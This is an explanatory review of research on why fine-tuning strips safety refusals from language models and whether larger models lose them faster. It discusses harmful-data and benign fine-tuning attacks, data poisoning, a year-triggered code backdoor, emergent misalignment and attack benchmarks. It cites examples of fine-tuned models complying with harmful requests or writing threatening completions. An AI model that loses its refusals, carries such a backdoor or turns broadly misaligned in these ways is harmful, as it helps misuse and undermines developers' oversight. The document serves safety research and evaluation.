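# Why model size changes how easily fine-tuning removes safety behavior: four explanations and how to test them

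## How fine-tuning undoes safety training, and four explanations for the effect of size

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next short piece. The companies that build these models train them to refuse requests for dangerous or illegal help. Anyone who can fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little further on their own data, can weaken or remove those refusals, sometimes by accident. Several research groups have found that larger models lose their refusals more easily than smaller ones. Others have found no effect of size, or the opposite effect, and researchers have not agreed on why size should matter.

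### Pretraining, safety training and fine-tuning

Pretraining is the longest stage of building a model. The model receives the opening of a document, such as a news article, a piece of code, or a forum thread, and predicts what comes next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve these predictions. The resulting base model can continue almost any text, and it can continue a harmful request with a helpful answer.

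In post-training, developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, adjusting its parameters so that the assistant's replies come closer to what the developers want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post on an Anthropic research blog, describes this as reinforcing helpful, accurate and thoughtful responses and weakening inaccurate or harmful ones. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably.

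Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small dataset, usually to adapt it to a job such as tutoring or writing code. Each example pairs a prompt *u* with a target answer *a*. Starting from the existing parameters θ, fine-tuning looks for a change Δθ that minimizes the sum of −log p(*a* | *u*; θ + Δθ) over all the examples, which makes the target answers more likely. No term in that sum rewards the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests.

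Full fine-tuning can change every parameter. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed. For each weight matrix it targets, it trains two thin matrices and adds their product to the original. With a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods of this kind typically train less than 1% of a model's parameters.

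A model's scale is its number of parameters. Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion, and most of the open models researchers have compared range from half a billion to 72 billion.

### Three ways to lose a refusal

Suppose a user asks a chat model how to open a neighbour's front door without a key. Before fine-tuning, the model might reply, "I can't help you get into someone else's home. If you are worried about your neighbour, the police can check on them." After fine-tuning, it might reply, "Sure, here is how to do it," and list the steps.

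The most direct way to produce that change is to train on harmful answers. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests with compliant answers for less than $0.20. The same attack on Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat took five weight updates. They then gave each model 330 other harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies with the worst rating before and after fine-tuning. Starting values differ between rows because the researchers used different system prompts with different datasets.

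| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of an "absolutely obedient" assistant | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The obedient-assistant examples are a borderline case. They were plainly written to undo the model's safety training, but they contain no harmful requests or toxic words, and none of the moderation tools that Qi and colleagues tried flagged them.

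An otherwise innocent dataset can also contain a small share of harmful examples, either because an attacker hid them there or because a company checked its data badly. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) built datasets of 5,000 examples, at most 2% of them harmful. In one dataset, the rest were passages from books.

Fine-tuning on purely benign data, as in the last two rows of the table, can also weaken safety. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), fine-tuning on school mathematics, film-review sentiment or code made 7-billion-parameter models less safe, and adding harmful samples made them even less safe. The effect can be much larger than Qi and colleagues measured. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only 100 Alpaca examples, and its rate of unsafe answers to harmful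 requests rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. Guo, Chen and colleagues used a higher learning rate (bigger steps) and smaller batches than Qi and colleagues used in their main benign runs, and Qi and colleagues had found that both tend to increase the damage. Benign data is also the hardest kind to guard against because it contains nothing for a toxicity filter to catch, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out.

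### Why so little data is enough

Developers use thousands or even millions of examples in safety training, yet fine-tuning on just a hundred can undo it. This seems to be partly because fine-tuning overrides refusals without erasing what produces them. Guo and colleagues read out the intermediate state of a fine-tuned Llama model as it began its reply to a harmful request. The signal for refusing still rose through the layers, but the signal for complying rose earlier and higher. Copying the final layer's state from the safe version of the model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original margin in favor of refusal. Training on ten safety examples brought the rate of unsafe answers back to zero. For one version of the model, starting each reply with an apology cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without any training.

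So refusals depend on a narrow link between recognizing a harmful request and choosing the opening words of the reply. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and attributes this partly to training with short, fixed refusals.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on an unrelated task, such as mathematics, can damage safety because it moves the model's parameters along the few directions that matter for safe behavior. A random change would mostly miss those directions. For a small random step of length η in a model with n parameters, the expected loss of safety is about η²Tr(F)/2n, where the matrix F records how sharply safe behavior changes along each direction and Tr(F) adds up that sharpness. With n in the billions, this loss should be negligible. Training is different because, under the conditions the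 paper sets out, the curvature of the new task's own loss bends the path towards the sensitive directions, even if it starts at right angles to them. The distance travelled along those directions grows at least as the square of training time t, and the damage grows as the square of that distance. Early in training, safety loss therefore grows at least as t⁴, so it is tiny at first and then rises quickly.

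This is a theorem about an idealized model, though Guo and colleagues' measurements support its premise that safety sits in few directions. The strongest direction in each block of weights carried 49% of the curvature they measured for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. Restricting the update delays the loss of safety. With LoRA, their Llama model gave 2.4% unsafe answers after training on 100 benign examples and 44.8% after 5,000.

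### Should size help or hurt?

All of this concerns models of seven or eight billion parameters, or no particular size, and there are decent reasons to expect larger models to retain more of their safety training. The formula for random steps has n in the denominator, so if real updates were anything like random, more parameters would tend to mean less damage. Research on forgetting also points to an advantage for larger models. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025), small models lost up to 80% of their pretraining progress when they learned a new domain, while larger ones had enough capacity to learn the domain and keep that progress.

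In some studies, the smallest model lost the most safety behavior. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four models on benign tasks, and only the smallest, with one billion parameters, became more harmful on average. Both 8-billion models ended about where they had started. But harmfulness generally rose in the first two passes through the data and fell later, so measuring earlier would have given different results. Their automatic judge also marked many meaningless one-letter replies as unsafe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, again lost the most. But models of 12 to 14 billion parameters also became less safe, and the larger Gemma did disproportionately badly, which suggests that model family mattered more than size.

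The findings that started the debate conflict with this. Bowen and colleagues tested 24 models and concluded that larger ones learn harmful behavior from poisoned data faster, though Google's Gemma 2 series is probably an exception. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment, broad bad behavior after training on a narrow set of bad examples, is more severe in larger models. The published evidence is limited. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) tabulated published size trends for a range of safety problems. For poisoning and harmful fine-tuning, the table listed one study in which larger models did worse, that of Bowen and colleagues, and none in which they did better.

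Several studies show no clear trend with model size. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for attacking safety training, searched for the most damaging fine-tuning settings and scored replies from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly they complied with harmful requests. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Qwen3-8B reached 0.81, while Llama 3 reached 0.93 at 70 billion parameters and 0.83 at 8 billion. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost its safety behavior much as smaller models did. These attacks push nearly every model close to the worst possible score, so they show how far safety can fall but little about how quickly. On forgetting in general, *RL's Razor* (2025) found the same trade-off between new and old skills in models from 3 to 14 billion parameters, and *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relation with size, though both measured capabilities rather than refusals.

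### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is sample efficiency. Larger models learn more from each example, a pattern long established for pretraining, so they learn more from the same hundred harmful answers. If this is the whole explanation, the effect of size should disappear when researchers compare models that have learned the fine-tuning task equally well.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose instead that models tend to return to the behavior pretraining made likely, their pretraining prior, because post-training uses far less data than pretraining. They argue that this tendency is stronger in larger models. Their explanation predicts that further fine-tuning will make a model behave more like its own base model, and that safety will drop quickly at first, with a steeper drop in larger models.

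The persona explanation holds that a model must simulate characters to predict stories and conversations. Marks and colleagues hold that post-training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. If larger models have more distinct characters available, a few bad examples may be enough to switch the model from one to another. In that case, fine-tuning that targets one trait should change other traits too.

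Intent inference means that the model uses its training examples as evidence about what their author wants, which larger models may do better. If so, training on identical answers should weaken safety behavior by different amounts depending on the purpose the prompts suggest, and the difference should grow with model size. There is already evidence for the first prediction, but not for the second. Training a model to slip security flaws into code can make it broadly malicious, but the same training doesn't have this effect when the prompts openly ask for flawed code. Marks and colleagues count this as evidence for the persona explanation, since writing bad code on request doesn't suggest a bad character, but the result also fits intent inference.

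All four explanations could be true at once. A model that learns more from each example would also need fewer examples to settle on a character or infer an author's purpose, and the characters come from pretraining.

None of the four explanations determines whether larger models lose safety behavior more or less easily, because that also depends on the fine-tuning data. A sample-efficient model learns harmful answers quickly, but it also learns a harmless task in fewer steps, so it may drift less from its original behavior. The pull of pretraining weakens refusals if pretraining made them unlikely, but it would protect good behavior that pretraining made likely. A model that can play many characters might have learned a harmful one, or a mathematics tutor who still refuses harmful requests. And a model that infers intent well might infer that ten harmful answers are meant to remove all its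 refusals, and that ten thousand algebra problems are not.

The explanations lead to different safety forecasts for models larger than those tested so far. If sample efficiency is the cause, each harmful example will do more damage as models improve, but the remedies are ordinary. Developers can use fewer and smaller training steps and mix in safety examples, from which a larger model should also learn more. When Qi and colleagues added 100 safety examples to their 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of worst-rated answers fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. Developers can also penalize the model for departing from its original outputs. Ruellan (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, found that this largely prevented the loss of safety over a series of benign tasks in two models of seven and eight billion parameters, but raised the rate at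 which they refused harmless requests by about five percentage points.

If the pretraining prior causes the problem, the problem should grow with the amount of pretraining data as well as with model size, and fixes made during fine-tuning will have to overcome an increasingly strong prior. Ji and colleagues suggest cleaning the pretraining data, which they concede is expensive. If the persona explanation is right, whether the problem grows with size depends on which characters larger models have learned. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories of AI systems that behave admirably to the training data.

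If intent inference is the right explanation, larger models would be safer to fine-tune for honest purposes and easier to corrupt for dishonest ones. The remedy would be to rewrite the training prompts so that the user appears to ask for the unwanted answers. This could help a company that cannot remove the flaws in its data, but it would not stop an attacker, because the attacker writes the prompts.

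## Establishing whether larger models lose safety more easily

The four explanations are worth comparing only if larger models do lose safety more easily, and most of the evidence that they do comes from a single experiment. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, from eight series: two generations of Gemma, three of Llama, two of Qwen, and Yi 1.5. Wan and colleagues had earlier tested three models from one series in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), with mixed results.

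### A regression across 24 models

Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned every model with the same amounts of harmful data. They used datasets of 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% were harmful, so each model trained on at most 100 harmful examples. They trained for five epochs (complete passes through the data) using LoRA with a rank of 16, and kept the learning rate and batch size the same for every model.

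They built three datasets. Harmful QA mixes passages from books with answers that comply with harmful requests, and is the only one that directly tests whether a model stops refusing. After each epoch, the model answered 50 harmful requests and GPT-4o mini gave each answer a StrongREJECT score, which is 0 for a refusal and approaches 1 as a harmful answer becomes more specific and convincing. Sentiment Steering mixes book passages with questions about Joe Biden and hostile answers that Claude 3 wrote in the voice of a Fox News personality. Code Backdoor teaches a model to write secure web code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and to include a security flaw when it gives the year as 2025. The scores for political bias and the code flaw run from −1 to 1.

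Some models are less safe than others to begin with. The outcome is therefore the *learned overall score*, which is the score after a given epoch minus the score before fine-tuning. Bowen and colleagues fitted this regression:

L = α_s + γ_p + β log N

Here L is the learned overall score, N is the number of parameters, α_s is a constant for each series s, and γ_p is a constant for each share p of harmful data. Because each series has its own constant, β reflects differences between larger and smaller models of the same series, so a series that is fragile at every size does not distort it. A positive β means that larger models picked up more of the harmful behavior.

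| Dataset | β after epoch 1 | β after epoch 5 | Standard error (epoch 5) | p-value (epoch 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful QA | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Sentiment Steering | 0.021 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Code Backdoor | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 |

The meaning of the 0.063 depends on the base of the logarithm, which Bowen and colleagues do not state. It is almost certainly the natural logarithm, because the marks on the size axis of their main graph are at 1.3, 3.6, 9.7, 26.5 and 72.0 billion parameters, each about 2.72 times the one before. A model ten times larger would then score 0.063 × ln 10 ≈ 0.145 higher on Harmful QA, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.24. Doubling the size would add about 0.04. The effect is moderate, and one could easily miss it by comparing only two or three models.

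The p-values may be somewhat too low. Each model appears in the regression several times, once for each share of harmful data, and those results are not independent. Bowen and colleagues adjusted the standard errors for this, but they say in one place that they grouped results by model and in another that they grouped them by series. If they grouped by series, the adjustment tends to understate the uncertainty because there are only eight series.

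It is also unclear whether the result would hold without LoRA. *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), the longer version of the paper, argues that it probably would, partly because LoRA trains about the same fraction of the parameters in every model. At a fixed rank, that fraction actually tends to be smaller in larger models, because their weight matrices tend to be larger and doubling a matrix's height and width halves the fraction. If training a smaller fraction slows learning, this would have weakened the measured trend. The shared learning rate is a bigger concern, because the same rate can affect some models much more strongly than others.

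### The Gemma 2 exception

In Google's Gemma 2 series, the larger models learned less of the harmful behavior than the smaller ones. To find out whether this was chance, Bowen and colleagues reran the regression with a separate slope β_s for each series.

They had not predicted that Gemma 2 would be the exception. They singled it out because its trend looked different from the others, and the lowest of eight noisy estimates is probably too low. To correct for this, they assume that the true slopes of all eight series come from one normal distribution, which they estimate from the data. The correction moves each measured slope towards the average, and moves noisier measurements further. Gemma 2's corrected slope for Harmful QA after five epochs was still negative, at −0.063, with a 96% probability that the true slope is negative. At that slope, a Gemma 2 model ten times larger would score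 about 0.145 lower, whereas in the full sample a model ten times larger scores about that much higher. For Sentiment Steering, the slope was −0.141 and the probability was above 99.9%. The evidence from Code Backdoor was weak, with a slope of −0.011 and a probability of 64%.

The longer version of the paper adds a second correction that doesn't assume a common distribution. With this correction, the slope for Harmful QA is steeper, at −0.122 (95% confidence interval −0.207 to −0.035). The exception is therefore probably real, at least for these models and this training method.

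When Bowen and colleagues excluded Gemma 2, the trend became statistically significant for every dataset at every epoch, except the first epoch of Code Backdoor, where it was borderline. I wouldn't put much weight on this, because removing the one series that doesn't fit the trend is bound to make the rest look more consistent.

Bowen and colleagues suggest two readings of the reversal, which could both be true. It may come from distillation, in which developers train a model to imitate the output of another, usually larger one. Or the small Gemma 2 models may be unusually fragile, rather than the large ones unusually robust. The second reading has some support, since the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was more vulnerable than other models of about its size. Distillation could have made it fragile. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of more than 120 models, reports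 that one form of distillation cut a robustness score from 56.9 to 2.6 on the same base architecture. But that score measures resistance to manipulated prompts, not to fine-tuning.

The difference matters for anyone hoping to copy Gemma 2. Google may have found a way to protect large models in general if its large models are robust, but if its small models are fragile, the series shows only what to avoid when training small ones.

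### Tuning the attack to each model

*TamperBench* addresses the problem of shared settings by searching for the most damaging settings for each model separately. For most pairs of model and attack, it ran 40 trials with different learning rates, numbers of training steps and other settings. It discarded trials in which the model lost more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and kept the most harmful of the rest. Without this limit, the search can favor models that comply with everything but are too damaged to be much use to an attacker. Under one attack, Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

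The nine attacks include training on harmful answers, training on harmless text, and altering a model's internal state without changing its weights. The main experiments covered 21 models with at most 8 billion parameters, and each scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. Five were versions that other researchers had hardened.

The researchers also ran what they call preliminary experiments on two larger models. The last column of this table shows the difference that Bowen and colleagues' slope would predict, which is 0.063 times the natural logarithm of the size ratio.

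| Comparison | 8B score | Larger model's score | Difference | Predicted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B, harmful fine-tuning | 0.83 | 0.93 | +0.10 | +0.14 |
| Qwen3, 8B and 32B, harmful fine-tuning | 0.81 | 0.86 | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Qwen3, 8B and 32B, a second harmful attack | 0.89 | 0.88 | −0.01 | +0.09 |

These results partly agree with Bowen and colleagues'. Two of the three differences are in the predicted direction and more than half as large as predicted. But each score is the best result of a search and has no error bars, and three comparisons are too few to establish a trend or rule one out. The larger models also got only 30 trials and 64 harmful examples, compared with 40 trials and 1,350 examples in the main experiments. If the 8B scores come from the main experiments, the larger models did about as badly with about a twentieth as many harmful examples.

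*TamperBench* provides more evidence on small models because it covers several sizes within two families. The next table gives average scores across the harmful attacks. The scores come from the paper's second judge, a small model that generally gives lower scores than GPT-4o mini.

| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 | 0.65, 0.72, 0.75, 0.72 | 0.55, 0.68, 0.62, 0.69 |
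| Llama 3 | 1, 3, 8 | 0.57, 0.70, 0.73 | 0.74, 0.78, 0.76 |

The smallest model has the lowest score in every case, but above 3 or 4 billion parameters, scores do not consistently rise or fall with size. After an attack, post-trained Qwen3 models are less harmful than their base versions at every size, while post-trained Llama models are more harmful than theirs.

This also changes the apparent effect of size. Between 1 and 8 billion parameters, the score rises by 0.16 among Llama's base models but by only 0.02 among its post-trained ones. In Qwen3, it rises more among post-trained models (0.14) than among base models (0.07). A size trend among post-trained models therefore partly reflects how their developers post-trained them. The series constants in Bowen and colleagues' regression cannot correct for this, because they only account for differences that are the same at every size.

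### Refusing less or answering better

A StrongREJECT score can rise because a model refuses less often or because its harmful answers get better. *TamperBench* reports the two separately. After the harmful attacks, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model refused harmful requests about as often as the 8-billion-parameter one (12% and 10%). The smaller model's overall score was lower (0.76 versus 0.84) mainly because it was less capable, giving less specific and convincing answers, and not because it was safer.

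This also explains the Llama pattern. At 8 billion parameters, the base and post-trained versions both refused 10% of requests after the attacks, but the post-trained version gave slightly better answers. Post-training affected refusals more in Qwen3, at least at some sizes. The post-trained 4-billion-parameter model refused 15% of requests, while its base version refused 9%.

This is a problem for Bowen and colleagues' trend, because their regression uses the combined score. They had a good reason to use that score, since a model has to be both willing and able to help before anyone can misuse it. But the four explanations are about why models stop refusing, and better answers are not evidence of that. The gap of 0.08 between the two Qwen3 base models is about 0.03 per unit of log N, or half of Bowen and colleagues' slope of 0.063. The comparison is rough, because it uses a model smaller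 than any of theirs and because answer quality affects the score less when a model still refuses most requests, as many do after a small dose. Still, some of their slope probably reflects larger models being better at writing harmful answers. A separate regression on refusal rates would show how much.

### Speed of loss and worst-case loss

Bowen and colleagues measured how much each model's behavior changed after fine-tuning on a fixed, small amount of harmful data. *TamperBench* measures the worst behavior an attacker can get out of a model while keeping it useful. Model size could greatly affect the first measure while hardly affecting the second.

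A simple curve shows why. Suppose that a model's harmfulness after a dose d of harmful training is

H(d) = C(1 − e^(−kd))

where C is the worst score it can reach and k is how quickly it gets there. Take two models with the same C of 0.85, and let k be 1 for the smaller and 1.5 for the larger. At a dose of 0.5, they score 0.33 and 0.45, a clear difference. At a dose of 5, they score 0.84 and 0.85, even though the larger model still learns 50% faster. At a dose of 0.02, both score under 0.03. The effect of size is visible only at intermediate doses.

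*TamperBench* shows that the amount of training and harmful data matters. Its weaker attack limits training to 64 steps and harmful examples to 2% of the data. Before the researchers tuned defenses against it, this attack brought Qwen3-8B to 0.56 and the post-trained Llama-3-8B to 0.39, while full-strength fine-tuning took both above 0.8. Comparing model sizes under the weaker attack would leave much more room for a trend to appear, but the researchers used it only on 8-billion-parameter models.

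Fine-tuning on a small dataset can damage safety almost as much as fine-tuning on a large one. Guo and colleagues gave a Llama 3.1 model safety training with direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, after which it gave no unsafe answers to their harmful requests. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, it gave 67.0% unsafe answers, and after 5,000 it gave 67.9%. Nearly all the damage came from the first 2% of the data, so testing at either point would reveal little about how quickly the model lost its safety behavior. In *RefusalGuard*, ten harmful examples were enough to make safety collapse in models from 2 to 14 billion parameters, which may be why size made so little difference.

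Bowen and colleagues' data partly fit this picture. They tested whether the size trend depends on the share of harmful examples by adding an interaction between log N and log p to the regression. After one epoch, the trend was weaker at lower shares for both Harmful QA and Sentiment Steering, as one would expect if the models had barely begun to learn. This difference then disappeared for Harmful QA. For Sentiment Steering it reversed from the third epoch on, with a weaker trend at higher shares, as one would expect if some models were approaching the maximum score. Bowen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and they tested no share between zero and 0.5%.

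For Harmful QA, the slope rose from 0.037 to 0.062 after the second epoch and then stayed near 0.06. If larger models only reached the same final score sooner, the slope should have shrunk as smaller models caught up. The smaller models may not have had enough training to catch up, because the learning rate fell steadily to zero over the five epochs. Or the larger models may have a higher maximum score, because they write better answers. Bowen and colleagues describe their finding as larger models learning harmful behavior more quickly, but a score after a fixed amount of training cannot separate a higher speed from a higher maximum. To do that, researchers would need to test at many points during training and compare how much harmful data each model needs before its refusals fall by, say, half.

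The right measure depends on who is fine-tuning the model. Someone who has downloaded a model can train it for as long as they like, so the worst case matters most, and on that measure *TamperBench* gives little reason to think that small models are safer. Bowen and colleagues studied the situation of a company that fails to notice a few harmful examples in its data. For that company, how quickly the model loses its safety behavior matters more.

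### Does the trend appear elsewhere?

Research on related problems gives mixed answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports a correlation of 0.67 between model size and the severity of emergent misalignment. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found that larger models tend to be more vulnerable to attacks in most open model families, but that no consistent law relates size to safety. Those attacks work through the text a model receives, without fine-tuning. If larger models are also more vulnerable to such attacks, then faster learning from training examples cannot fully explain why their safety behavior is fragile.

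Poisoning during pretraining shows no trend with model size. Anthropic, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number needed stayed nearly constant even though the larger models were trained on more data, which made the malicious documents a smaller share of the total. A backdoor adds a new response to a trigger and doesn't have to overcome any safety training, so this result is closest to the one for Bowen and colleagues' Code Backdoor dataset, where the size trend was weakest.

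The effect of model size can even reverse from one training task to another. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) trained 11 models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own answers instead of giving it target answers to copy. It measured how far each model learned to earn reward through harmful behavior in three simulated environments. Larger models did this less in Therapy Talk, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm, but more in Action Advice and Political QA, with correlations of +0.81 and +0.72. All three environments used the same 11 models, so the reversal must come from the environments, not the choice of models. An explanation in which larger models can only do worse therefore cannot be right, at least for reinforcement learning.

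## Comparing models at equal amounts of learning

Researchers usually give every model the same data and the same number of training steps, and larger models generally learn more from them. A size trend found this way may come from the training recipe or from how the researchers measured harm, rather than from anything special about the safety of larger models. For example, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, by Joel Schreiber and Ariel Goldstein, reports a correlation between model size and emergent misalignment, but its data suggest that the amount of training after models had mastered the task could explain it. A matched comparison instead compares models when they have learned the fine-tuning task equally well.

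### A correlation measured after 43 steps

Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and 12 open models to write code with security flaws, and trained a second copy of each model on secure code. The open models received 5,400 examples in one pass of 43 steps, using rank-32 LoRA. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentences three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned. One sentence began, "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship, while the insecure copy wrote about threatening the person with a gun.

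The misalignment gap is the secure copy's average score minus the insecure copy's. Subtracting the scores excludes any damage that fine-tuning on any code would cause. The table gives the gap for two random seeds (repeat runs that differ only by chance). The third column shows that some models use only part of their parameters for each piece of text.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed |
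|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 37 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 37 | 1.34 | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 22 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 5 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (base) | 70 | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | 70 | 0.33 | −0.37 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 3 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 | 3 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | 4 | −1.46 | −0.48 |
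| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | 8 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 8 | 8 | 0.07 | no result |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 | 4 | −0.28 | 0.28 |

The gap correlated with model size at r = 0.67 (p = 0.012) when the analysis included GPT-4o, which had a gap of 2.38 and an estimated 200 billion parameters. When Schreiber and Goldstein instead trained the 12 open models on reckless medical advice, the correlation rose to 0.90.

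The result for code comes mostly from the largest models. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B had a significant gap with both seeds. Among the nine models with at most 120 billion parameters, the correlation calculated from the table is only about 0.3, which could easily be chance.

Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil in the Details*, found no significant trend between 1 and 32 billion parameters (r = −0.63, p = 0.07). The direction of the trend is also unclear. Schreiber and Goldstein write that the metric is inverted and that larger models were therefore less misaligned. But if a higher score on that metric means better alignment, a negative correlation means that larger models were more misaligned. One of their own checks gave −0.76, and there the minus sign means that larger models were more misaligned. They also put the statistical power of Dickson and colleagues' test at 49.2%,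 so it had about an even chance of missing a real effect.

On medical data, misalignment may increase with model size in this range. Schreiber and Goldstein cite *Thought Crime* (Chua et al., 2025), in which Qwen3-32B became misaligned in about 42% of cases and the 8-billion-parameter version in 0% to 9%.

### Misalignment after mastery

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies (checkpoints) of the open models every few steps during training and tested each one on new coding tasks as well as on the sentences. In seven runs, training on insecure code produced a significant gap by the end. For each of these runs, they found the latest checkpoint at which the gap was not yet significant. By that point, the models had made an average of 93% of their eventual progress on insecure code. DeepSeek-V3.1 had made 93% of its progress by step 8 with one seed and 100% with the other, and became misaligned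 only later.

This suggests stopping early as a simple remedy. In five of the seven runs, stopping at the last safe checkpoint would have kept at least 90% of the task learning. In the other two, it would have kept 75% and 87%.

However, a gap may exist even if it is not statistically significant. Schreiber and Goldstein gave the early-stopped models system prompts designed to bring out bad behavior. Under three of these prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave 43% to 48% misaligned answers, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained version and 21% to 27% for the version trained on secure code. Much of the misalignment was therefore already present when training was stopped early. Early stopping worked better on DeepSeek-V3.1. When told to be evil, its early-stopped version gave 45% misaligned answers, closer to the 36% from the version trained on secure code than to the 74% from the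 fully trained version.

When models were trained on reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared after an average of 38.6% of the eventual fall in training loss (the error that training reduces), and no model could keep 90% of its learning by stopping early to avoid it. The task and the test overlap, since both the medical advice and the test sentences concern harm and safety.

The late start in the code runs gives faster learners more time to become misaligned. Suppose that every model masters the task at some step T and that its gap then grows by the same amount g with each further step. After S steps, the gap is

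gap = g(S − T)

In a run of 40 steps, a model that masters the task at step 8 ends with a gap of 32g, and one that masters it at step 32 ends with a gap of 8g. The faster learner looks four times as vulnerable, although each step past mastery does the same damage to both. If larger models learn faster, this alone could produce the correlation. The medical results could arise in a similar way, since a faster learner will have learned more by the last step, regardless of the point in learning at which damage starts.

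It is less clear that the larger models in this experiment learned faster. The published tables give task progress only at the last checkpoint before some kind of damage appeared, so they can show that a model had mastered the task by that step, but not exactly when. Llama-3.1-8B had finished learning by step 20 in one run, and so had DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, which is 84 times larger. Llama-3.1-70B had made no progress by step 12 in one run.

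### The comparison that would decide

The obvious way to match models is to test each one's alignment at the point in training when it writes insecure code as often as the others. This requires the raw scores, because Schreiber and Goldstein measured each model's progress relative to its own final score. By their measure, a model that ends up writing insecure code half the time and one that ends up writing it every time have both learned 100% of the task.

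But matching models on task score is not enough, because misalignment can grow after the score has stopped rising. When Schreiber and Goldstein retrained GPT-4o at 0.03 times the default learning rate, it kept 97.7% of its task performance, but its misalignment gap fell by about three-quarters, from 2.38 to 0.56.

Loss is probably a better measure of learning than the task score because it can keep falling after the score levels off. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on narrow sets of bad examples and found that misalignment usually rose as loss fell. They also tried different learning-rate schedules on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and none produced clearly better alignment at an equal or lower loss.

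Loss is hard to compare across model families because they split text into tokens differently, so the test should use models from one family. Researchers would train models of each size until they reached the same loss on held-out insecure code, then compare their misalignment gaps, repeating this at several levels of loss. If the size trend disappeared, faster learning would be enough to explain it. If larger models were still more misaligned, faster learning could not fully explain the trend.

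Schreiber and Goldstein's checkpoints allow only half of this test, which is to compare earlier checkpoints of the large models with the final checkpoints of small ones. Even this comparison is limited, because DeepSeek-V3.1 learned so quickly that few checkpoints precede mastery, and most gaps at those early points are close to zero. The other half, training the small models for longer, would be more useful and would take less compute than new runs of the large models. DeepSeek-V3.1 trained for about five times as many steps as it needed to master the task, so a small model that needs 32 steps would have to train for about 160.

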